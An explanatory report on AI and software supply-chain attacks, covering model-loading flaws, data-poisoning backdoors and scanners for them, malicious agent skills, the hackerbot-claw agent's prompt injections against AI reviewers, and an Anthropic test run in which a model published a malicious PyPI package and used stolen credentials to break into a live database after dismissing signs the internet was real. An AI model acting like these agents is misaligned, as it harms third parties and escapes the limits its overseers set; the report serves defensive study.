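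A model's weights need code to run them. For common designs, the user's library already has that code. A new design may come with its own Python files, which Hugging Face's Transformers library will download and run if the user turns on an option to trust remote code. The model's configuration file specifies which of those files to use. A developer who insists on safetensors but turns on this option still runs a stranger's code. Unless the developer also pins the version, the stranger can change that code after the developer has read it. Some datasets had a similar weakness because they came with loading scripts, which Hugging Face's datasets library stopped supporting in 2025.

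Safer loading modes have also had flaws. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has a restricted mode meant to load only weights and a few harmless objects from a pickle file. In April 2025 its developers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even in this mode in versions up to 2.5.1. Keras, another such library, had a flaw, fixed in March 2025, that let an attacker use a configuration file inside a saved model to call functions of their choice despite the library's safe mode. In both cases, users who had chosen the safer setting were still exposed until they upgraded.

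### Malicious uploads and reused names

People have used these routes on public hubs. Cesarano and Monperrus mention a February 2024 disclosure of roughly 100 Hugging Face models that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Later that year, Zhao and colleagues reported on MalHug, a system that had monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on the site. It found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. That is about one malicious model in 7,700, counting only those the system could recognize.

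Attackers can take over model names too. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name. In September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that a stranger could register the name of a deleted account and upload a different model under the old address. Google's and Microsoft's model catalogs still pointed to some abandoned names, which let the researchers run their own code there. Pinning an exact revision of the model protects against this. npm's trusted publishing had much the same flaw a year later.

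Scanners are not good enough to make pickle safe. Kellas and colleagues found in 2025 that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the format, and that the scanners they tested missed some models already known to be malicious. Their own tool, PickleBall, works out which functions a given library needs to load its models and blocks all others, rather than trying to recognize malware. In their tests it rejected every malicious model but also about a fifth of the harmless ones. That is a real drawback, but someone can usually convert the rejected harmless models to safetensors on an isolated machine.

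### A hidden behavior from 250 documents

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, much of which comes from public websites. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

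Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly worse text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

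The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had depended on this percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack.

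The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but doesn't steal anything. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not writing enough of them.

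Hu, Hu and colleagues closed part of this gap in October 2026 with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the initial training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this later training, and an ordinary piece of text that could appear on a victim's machine anyway triggered the agent to issue a command the attacker had chosen. The largest agent did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest for 13.1%.

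The attack was less reliable on any one attempt than those figures make it look. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8% would be enough to produce the 92.7%. A rare phrase worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5% for the largest agent. The poison also made up 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens (pieces of words), compared with 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. The trigger still worked occasionally on the largest agent when the poison was only 0.0005% of the data, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can reliably take over an agent.

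Ordinary testing would not have revealed any of this. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

### Looking for the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior, and it works in three main stages:

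1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models tend to recite the examples that poisoned them, often including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the model process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and makes its output different and more predictable.

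The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model the researchers examined, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a strong result for a method that makes so few assumptions, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of clearing all 13. On a hub with a million models, 100 of them poisoned, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms alongside about 88 correct detections. The scanner is also weaker when the planted behavior varies, as with a model that writes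 insecure code. Microsoft recommends it as one defense among several.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which bad behavior to look for but not the trigger. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually improving a guess never found it. A simpler method tried each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behavior. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

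The researchers had put the trigger among the candidates, so this shows that a defender could often recognize the trigger after trying it. Trying every token individually is feasible, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases, which is too many to try. A candidate's ranking first also means little in some models, including one in which 97% of the random candidates produced the bad behavior too. Hughes and colleagues sensibly treat a model that misbehaves so easily as suspicious, even if nobody finds the trigger.

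Some backdoors have no fixed trigger phrase. One in *ToxScreen* made the model speak badly of a particular person whenever that person came up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts related to such triggers, but not the triggers themselves. For a backdoor set off by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing an archaic character, none of which activated the backdoor. Those prompts might still be enough to make an auditor look further.

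*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a backdoor's trigger by analyzing a model's weights, without running the model. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, both models had only about 350 million parameters, and training against the method could push the trigger off the top of the overall ranking.

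*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Harmless instructions also trigger changes in a model's behavior, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish", so a search for every trigger would turn up countless harmless ones. The claim is too strong in general, because Microsoft's scanner found most of its test backdoors without knowing their purpose. But those backdoors were easy targets with one fixed output each, and the argument is much more convincing for subtle behaviors.

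Defenders can also watch what an agent does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor triggered by a certain date. On that date, the agent gives the user the same answer as on any other, but also sends credentials to the attacker. Filtering the agent's input won't help, because agents normally read dates. A monitor that checks each action before it runs might block the transfer even if defenders don't know the trigger.

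There appears to be no public case of an AI agent poisoning a model that other people then used. Agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but that is different from poisoning a model hosted there. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a language model wrote the poisoned documents, but people designed the attack and trained the models. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since a good backdoor would be hard to notice and harder to trace to whoever planted it.

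### What a signed model proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which hosts Sigstore and SLSA, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. A large model can consist of dozens of files, so the tool computes a digest of each one, puts the digests in a list and signs the list. The publisher can sign with Sigstore or an ordinary key. As with a signed package, a user who knows which publisher to expect can detect a changed or missing file, or a different model that someone uploaded under an abandoned account name.

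A model's signature doesn't show how the publisher made it. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signed records of the datasets, code, settings and software behind a training run, tied to the digest of the finished model. They also want publishers to state whether a model includes its own code and which file formats it uses. An organization would check this information at a gate before letting a model into its systems. In their example, a model from a public hub arrives unsigned and in a format that can run code. The gate holds it until somebody converts it to a safer format or supplies the missing evidence.

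This seems a good way to stop teams from making exceptions for whatever model they need that day. It is a proposal so far, without measured results, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can't fully detect subtle backdoors. The different kinds of evidence leave different gaps:

| Evidence | What it shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matching digest | This is the file that somebody recorded | The recorded file was already malicious |
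| Valid model signature | The expected publisher approved exactly these files | The publisher is dishonest, or didn't know about a backdoor |
| Signed training record | The training service reported this data, code and software | The data contained poison, or an intruder controlled the service |
| Weights in safetensors | Loading the weights calls no function that the file names | The model comes with other code, or the weights hide a behavior |

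### Why nobody simply trains the model again

Independently rebuilding ordinary software can expose a compromised build server, but repeating a model's training run seldom gives the same digest, even when nobody has tampered with anything. Cesarano and Monperrus trace this partly to how computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and does the same after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors do many additions at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Over millions of training steps, the small rounding differences accumulate and change the final weights.

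A mismatch therefore proves nothing. An intruder in the training cluster could also produce a backdoored model with a valid record. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and outsiders often don't have the data. If the training data was poisoned from the start, even an exact repeat would reproduce the backdoor, just as an honest rebuild from malicious source code produces the same malicious program.

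Some steps do give identical results when repeated, so Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking those separately. An outsider can repeat the data preparation or the conversion of finished weights to another format and compare digests. For the training step itself, they suggest either records signed by secure hardware or a statistical test of whether a second run falls within the normal range. Neither yet exists for training runs on the scale of the largest models.

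### Agent skills

A skill is a set of instructions, often with code, that teaches an AI agent to do a particular job, such as deploying a website. Users install skills from public marketplaces much as developers install packages. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, as it was in early 2026. Anyone could publish a skill there without review or a signature, and the skill ran with all of the agent's permissions. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can therefore act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

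In January and February 2026, attackers published hundreds of skills that installed a credential-stealing program, in a campaign called ClawHavoc. The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on the marketplace, 335 of them from this campaign. Another company, Bitdefender, found that about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first weeks were malicious.

Studies of larger collections found much lower shares of malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 by observing what they did, and attributed 54.1% of the activity to a single actor. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills, flagged 620 and confirmed 400 by hand. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and reported 82 that hid an attack behind a legitimate-looking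 function.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, mid-February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |

The 12% figure and the later figures of well under 1% were counted differently, so the fall doesn't show that the danger has passed. Koi counted malicious skills in one marketplace in the middle of a campaign, while the larger studies covered several marketplaces and counted only skills that their tools flagged and people then confirmed. Totals differ even for OpenClaw's marketplace alone. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages by including ones from the marketplace's history, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathers 703. A few attackers account for most of these,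 so the number of malicious skills is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

Researchers also disagree about how new the threat is. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) emphasizes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI system will read them and may follow them. Ordinary malware scanners often miss this because there may be no malicious code to find. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of its 703 examples are familiar supply-chain attacks in a new setting. It has better evidence than the first paper on what attackers usually do, but it also identifies a problem specific to skills. Because the agent is in the middle of a job, stealing a password can look like logging in, and running a stranger's program can look like setup.

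### A clean skill that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel. On 5 July the attacker published harmless copies of the skills of an AI tool called Paperclip under a look-alike name, and they began to collect installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that led agents to download and run a credential-stealing program. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. That day the skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

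Zenity noticed the malicious skills on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the marketplace displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls these downloads in its headline. The total combines installs of related skills, may count one user many times, and includes installs from before the skills turned malicious, so it doesn't measure the number of victims. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected, and it doesn't report that an AI agent ran the campaign.

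The same attacker published two malicious Python packages on PyPI that July. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed up for 22 days after turning malicious. Defenders of package registries have had years to build scanners and reporting channels, and skill marketplaces had not caught up.

A seven-day waiting period for each new version would still have left users exposed for 15 of those 22 days. Pinning would have worked better, because a user who had reviewed the 5 July copy and pinned its digest would have kept the harmless instructions. But a digest covers only the files in the bundle. If a skill tells the agent to fetch something else from the internet, whoever controls that address can change what the agent receives at any time.

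Scanning by the marketplaces has not been enough. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had protections. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, is stricter and checks whether a skill could do more than it declares, such as reading files when it claims only to search the web. On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms, and its published score implies that it caught 250 of the malicious ones. But a skill that deploys websites would normally request credentials and internet access, so a malicious one could declare both, pass this check, and still misuse them. The user therefore also has to limit which credentials the agent holds and where it can send data.

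## hackerbot-claw, February 2026: an agent that attacked build pipelines

Build pipelines need similar limits because they hold a project's credentials and often run as soon as a stranger opens a pull request. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched for pipelines without them. The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) compiled the main record of the campaign, *hackerbot-claw*, for StepSecurity.

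### The targets

The hackerbot-claw account was created on 20 February. Cohen (2026) puts its active operations up to 28 February at about 37 hours. It attacked one more project on 2 March. The dates below come from Orca Security.

| Date | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The attacker's code probably ran, because a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes |
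| 27 February | Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The code ran, but the attacker could not change the main branch or any release |
| 28 February | awesome-go, one of GitHub's most popular repositories | The code ran and sent the attacker a credential that could change the project |
| 28 February | Akri, a cloud-computing project | The code ran |
| 28 February | ambient-code's platform | An AI reviewer refused the attacker's instructions twice |
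| 28 February | Trivy, a security scanner | The code ran, and the project lost control of its repository, probably to a different attacker |
| 2 March | RustPython, a version of Python | The pipeline started to run the attacker's command, which failed because of an encoding mistake |

Reports that count six targets stop at 28 February, and those that count seven include RustPython. Neither count includes a second Datadog repository, datadog-agent, where the attacker tried to manipulate an AI system that sorts bug reports.

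The number of successes varies even within Sharma's report, which gives at least four in one place, five in another and at least six out of seven in a third. The attacker's code definitely ran at awesome-go, Akri and Trivy, and Datadog later confirmed a fourth case, its own. Microsoft's probable case makes five, and the failed command at RustPython makes six if it counts. Running code is also a weak measure of success, since the consequences ranged from a harmless extra branch to a stolen credential.

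### How autonomous was it?

Nobody has publicly identified the operator. According to the account's profile, the agent used an index of 47 kinds of weakness to scan projects, check what it found and attack. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* claims, without giving evidence, that the attacker used OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose skill marketplace attackers had filled with malware that winter. Robinson (2026), in the OpenSSF advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, calls the campaign autonomous, while Cohen more cautiously calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

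The attacker's behavior fits an AI agent. It tailored its method to each project's pipeline, and its messages to Datadog's AI system referred to defensive instructions Datadog had given that system. But a person with a good script could have done the same, and no one has published the agent's logs or its operator's instructions. AI was probably involved, but the claim that no person chose the targets or intervened rests mostly on the account's description of itself.

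The attacker made six attempts at awesome-go over 18 hours, and the first four failed. According to Sharma, those failures came from trouble fetching the code, so the attacker was fixing its own attack, not getting around a defense. When an AI reviewer at ambient-code refused the attacker's instructions, the attacker tried a subtler version, which also failed. The campaign includes no clear case of the agent defeating a working control.

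The "research" label is also hard to accept, because the account ran code on other people's systems without permission and sent a working credential to its own server. GitHub later removed the account.

### Running a stranger's code with the project's credentials

GitHub can test a stranger's pull request without giving the test access to the project's secrets. It also has a setting that gives the job access, because some useful jobs need it. For example, the maintainers of the date package might want to label every new pull request automatically, and the labeling job needs permission to do that. The job is reasonably safe as long as it never runs anything from the pull request. If somebody later adds a step that runs the stranger's tests, those tests can do anything the job can before a maintainer has reviewed the code.

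Several targets had made roughly this mistake. Others put text chosen by the stranger, such as a file or branch name, directly into a command, and the computer ran part of that text as another command. At Akri and Datadog, anyone with a GitHub account could start the vulnerable job by leaving a comment.

Robinson recommends running the stranger's code in a job that holds no credentials, and keeping the credentials in a separate job that never runs that code. The separation has to cover everything the two jobs share, including caches. At TanStack, three months later, malicious files got from one job to the other through a cache.

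These attack methods were already known. OpenSSF had published guidance on them in August 2024, and ARMO points to an earlier attack with almost the same pattern that prompted a CISA alert. Snyk dates Trivy's vulnerable job to October 2025. Boost Security's scanner flagged it on 29 November, three months before the attack, and the company says the free version of its scanner would have found it too. In its account, the company doesn't say whether it warned Trivy's maintainers.

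The weakness persists partly because a vulnerable job works normally until someone attacks it, so nothing prompts a maintainer to look at it again. Even people who know the danger can miss a route for attack. Pillar Security's *Hackerbot-Claw* reports that Trivy's job contained a comment saying that code from the pull request was "never executed". But the job used a small helper component stored in the same repository, and it loaded the pull request's copy of that component. A scanner that checks every job for the pattern is probably more reliable than a maintainer's memory, if someone acts on the results.

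### Why Datadog lost so little

The vulnerable jobs at Datadog and awesome-go both had permission to change the repository's contents and edit pull requests. Sharma says this was enough for an attacker to alter awesome-go's code and accept pull requests, though he doesn't report that anyone did so. The awesome-go job only checked the quality of contributions and did not need such broad permissions.

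Datadog could not remove its job's permission to update files, because the job needed it. Instead, rules that apply to all of Datadog's repositories protected it. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper explain in *When an AI agent came knocking* that every change to a main branch must go through a pull request, and that automated jobs cannot create or approve one. The rules also restrict who can create or move the labels that mark releases. Two minutes after its code ran, the attacker used the job's credential to add a new branch with a harmless change. The attacker could not get any further, and the job had no important secrets to steal.

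Datadog's AI detection system flagged the first pull request about half a minute after it arrived, but by then the pipeline had tried to run the attacker's command. Detection helped Datadog respond, and a fix was in place about 11 hours after the first attempt. Until then, limits on the job's permissions contained the damage.

This is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. It worked here after an earlier control had failed. Datadog had also been replacing long-lived credentials with short-lived ones created for a single job, and removing unused secrets across thousands of repositories. That takes a security team, which a volunteer project doesn't have, but a small project can still set its jobs to read-only by default and require a pull request for changes to its main branch.

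Sharma argues that another limit, allowing pipelines to connect only to approved addresses, would have stopped every attack in the campaign, because all of them relied on the pipeline contacting the attacker's server. This seems right for these attacks, but StepSecurity sells a product that does this. None of the accounts describes a target using such a product, so the campaign didn't test the defense.

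### The AI reviewer that refused

ambient-code used Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review pull requests automatically. The reviewer reads a file in which the project keeps standing instructions for AI tools. The attacker sent a pull request that replaced this file with new instructions, and the pipeline loaded the stranger's version. It told the reviewer to alter the project's front page, save the change to the repository and post a false approval.

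Claude recognized the instructions as an attack, refused to follow them and posted a warning at the top of its review. The attacker then sent a second pull request in which the instructions looked like ordinary review policy. Claude refused to follow these too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. Claude also advised the maintainers to require human review of any change to the instruction file.

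The attacker tried a similar attack on Datadog on 27 February, filing two bug reports that contained instructions for the AI system that assigns reports to teams. This system also used Claude, and it ignored the instructions both times and kept assigning reports.

Sharma's account describes two defenses at ambient-code, although he concludes that the AI reviewer's recognition of the attack was the only defense that held in the campaign. The other was the reviewer's limited permissions. Its tools let it read pull requests and post comments, but not change files or save anything to the repository. If the instructions had fooled it, it still could not have altered the front page, but it could have posted the false approval, which needed only permission to comment.

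Four refusals in four attempts are encouraging but too few to show how reliable such a reviewer is. Hamsen and colleagues cite test results for prompt injection against several Claude models. An attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, ten attempts gave a 58.4% chance. If those ten attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each had about an 8% chance of success, and even Haiku 4.5 would refuse four in a row 70% of the time.

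An agent can make a hundred attempts with little effort, so it is safer to design the pipeline assuming one will eventually succeed. Hamsen and colleagues advise keeping secrets out of the step where the AI runs, giving the AI only the tools it needs, and checking its output as carefully as text from a stranger. When they wrote, more than 10,000 public pipelines were using Claude's review tool.

### Who took over Trivy?

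Aqua Security's Trivy checks software for known security flaws, and thousands of organizations run it in their pipelines. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw's code ran in Trivy's own pipeline. Nineteen minutes later, someone used a stolen token to deface the project's front page with a joking message that the token had leaked and was now revoked. Attackers soon deleted years of releases, made the repository private, replaced it with an empty one, and uploaded a suspicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors.

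The token belonged to an automated account called aqua-bot. Proulx (2026) found in *20 Days Later* that at least 33 jobs across Aqua's repositories used it. A mistake in one job therefore exposed much of the organization, whereas the credential stolen at awesome-go came from a single repository's job.

Sharma's claim that hackerbot-claw was responsible for the whole takeover, which many reports repeated, now looks doubtful. Boost Security found that another account, MegaGame10418, had attacked the same weakness about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began, and had probably received the token within ten minutes. A Trivy maintainer at first thought the same attacker was behind both accounts. According to *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*, on Stéphane Robert's blog, the evidence for this included matching country codes and software identifiers.

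Aqua's later post-mortem found that hackerbot-claw's behavior and software identifier differed from those in the other events. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), published on ramimac.me, a site run by a researcher at the security company Wiz, quotes this finding and rates the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false. The later finding deserves more weight because it followed a fuller investigation. Still, aqua-bot created branches named with the same two emojis that hackerbot-claw used elsewhere, so the agent probably got the token. Most likely, two attackers used the same vulnerability within about a day, and the one who did lasting damage was probably not the AI agent.

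### A clean-up that left the attackers inside

Trivy's team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials. On 19 March attackers used aqua-bot again to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered two components that other projects use to run Trivy in their pipelines. Users normally select a version of such a component by its tag, a label that whoever controls the repository can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the main component to versions that stole credentials.

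Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the attackers kept access because the replacement of credentials was "not fully comprehensive" and some still worked. According to the project's security advisory, republished as GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, the team did not revoke all the credentials at once. The process took a few days, when the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

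Suppose a thief has two of a project's tokens, A and B, and B can read the place where the project stores its secrets. On Monday the maintainers replace A and store the new one, which the thief copies using B. On Wednesday the maintainers replace B, but the thief still has a working copy of the new A. The safe method is to revoke every exposed credential before issuing any replacements, although all the automation that depends on those credentials stops until the replacements are in place.

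This may not be exactly what happened at Trivy. Proulx first reported that nobody had replaced aqua-bot's main token. He corrected this after another researcher noticed that scheduled jobs had failed six times around 28 February and then recovered, as they would if the token had been replaced. On 20 March he still considered it an open question how the attackers got back in. The advisory says only that the gap "could have" let them keep access. Aqua's account establishes that incomplete replacement of credentials led to the second compromise, but not which credential survived or how.

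The attackers returned again, which makes Aqua's explanation more convincing. Aqua believed it had contained the attack on the evening of 19 March, but three days later the attackers published two more malicious container images and made some of the company's internal repositories public. Proulx had also warned that Trivy's signing key, in use since 2019, had been accessible to the malicious build and still hadn't been replaced. According to itaysk in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, the team finally carried out a full reset that invalidated all earlier credentials.

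### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The malicious components stole credentials and then ran the normal security scan, so users saw the output they expected. Proulx counts more than 10,000 automated jobs that refer to the main component, which stayed compromised for almost 12 hours.

One likely victim was LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a single interface to AI models from many companies. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, which were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the team believes the attack came through Trivy, the security scanner in its pipeline. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* adds that LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy's version and that the malware stole LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token. Microsoft's *Detecting, investigating, defending against Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) also treats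 the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks as one campaign, because the malware worked in much the same way and packed stolen data into a file with the same name.

There is therefore strong evidence linking Trivy's incomplete clean-up to the LiteLLM attack, though LiteLLM says only that it believes the two are connected. The evidence linking these attacks to an AI agent is much weaker. Aqua attributes the March attacks to TeamPCP, the group suspected in the TanStack attack, because the malware contained the group's name and resembled its earlier tools. According to ramimac.me, two alleged TeamPCP members were arrested in August 2026.

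The LiteLLM malware was discovered because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash the machines it infected, as Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* describes. A one-day waiting period would have kept both versions out. The delay might not have helped against Trivy's moved tags, because the attackers copied the original release dates onto the altered code.

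Pinning protected users in both cases. Projects that had pinned Trivy's components to the digest of a safe version were unaffected. So were people who used LiteLLM's official container image, because it pinned its dependencies and didn't use the malicious packages.

One of Trivy's tags, 0.35.0, was not altered, but the reason is disputed. According to the advisory, it was protected by a GitHub feature that locks a release after publication. Aqua gives the same explanation in one place, but elsewhere suggests that the attackers skipped this tag because it already pointed to the code they were using as their base. Aqua also warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags, possibly because the attackers had locked them after moving them, since the lock preserves whatever is there when it is applied.

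To make the malicious release, the attackers changed Trivy's release job so that it pinned a standard GitHub component to an exact digest, which looks like good security practice. The digest belonged to a forged version that carried a well-known developer's name and downloaded the attackers' code. A reviewer who saw only that the component was pinned would have approved of the change, so reviewers also have to check where the pinned version came from.

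## Anthropic's test, 2026: a model published a malicious Python package

During a security test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 made a malicious package and published it on PyPI on 18 July 2026. Anthropic later released the transcript of the run, which is 1,022 pages long according to *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026). The evidence is much better here than for hackerbot-claw, whose operator has published no logs, so outsiders don't know how much it did by itself.

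Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes this as the second of three cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test.

### From a missing package to a real victim

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and find hidden information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for Anthropic, supplied the environment and a made-up company to attack. The prompt described Mythos 5's environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. The internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

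In a document for the fictional company's new developers, Mythos 5 found an instruction to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic finds it plausible that the exercise's designers intended this solution, but isn't sure. The attack would have harmed nobody in a sealed simulation.

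The model spent most of the run trying to get the package onto PyPI. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get an email address. It found no free number and tried several ways to get money for one, all of which failed. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI did not block. In a September reassessment, Anthropic counts 1,881 actions in the run. The model had settled on its plan by about action 70 but published nothing until about action 1,395.

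Fifteen real systems then installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

Sharma (2026) emphasizes in *Anthropic Incident* that no human attacker was involved at any step. No human chose the package, registry or victims, which makes the case a much clearer example of an autonomous attack than hackerbot-claw. But people had instructed the model to attack something and had left the connection open.

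### Eighteen minutes or an hour?

Anthropic first wrote that the package was public for roughly an hour. In September it gave 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour. PyPI's log suggests an even shorter time. Hakan, a journalist, used the log to confirm an outsider's guess that the package was mlflow-ui, and found that PyPI had quarantined it (blocked installation pending investigation) within 18 minutes. The log shows that the project was created at 11:27 UTC. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), lists three versions and was published at 11:43, 16 minutes later, which fits Hakan's finding well.

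PyPI's statistics show 19 downloads by pip that day, which is consistent with 15 systems because one system can download more than one version. The genuine MLflow package, whose name mlflow-ui resembles, had 778,243 downloads.

Anthropic says PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, while Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna with spotting the malware and warning others. Both could be true, because reports from people PyPI trusts carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine, as PyPI (2026) explained after an attack on the telnyx package. Neither account establishes whose report, if anyone's, triggered the removal in July.

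Anthropic learned of the attack six days later, when it reviewed its transcripts. It was able to reach two of the three organizations affected by the incidents before it published its report, and neither had noticed anything.

### Did the model know the internet was real?

When PyPI's registration page tried to block bots, Mythos 5 wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself not to worry. It didn't recognize the certificate authorities for its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the computers' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. When the security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

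In July Anthropic mostly accepted this reasoning. It judged the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had misunderstood where they were more than they had acted against their developers' intentions. It conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior. In September it withdrew the milder judgment and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. It now attributes the attack to biased reasoning and recklessness.

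Several experiments led to this change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. The model could therefore recognize the real internet, but during the run it had clearly labeled such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%.

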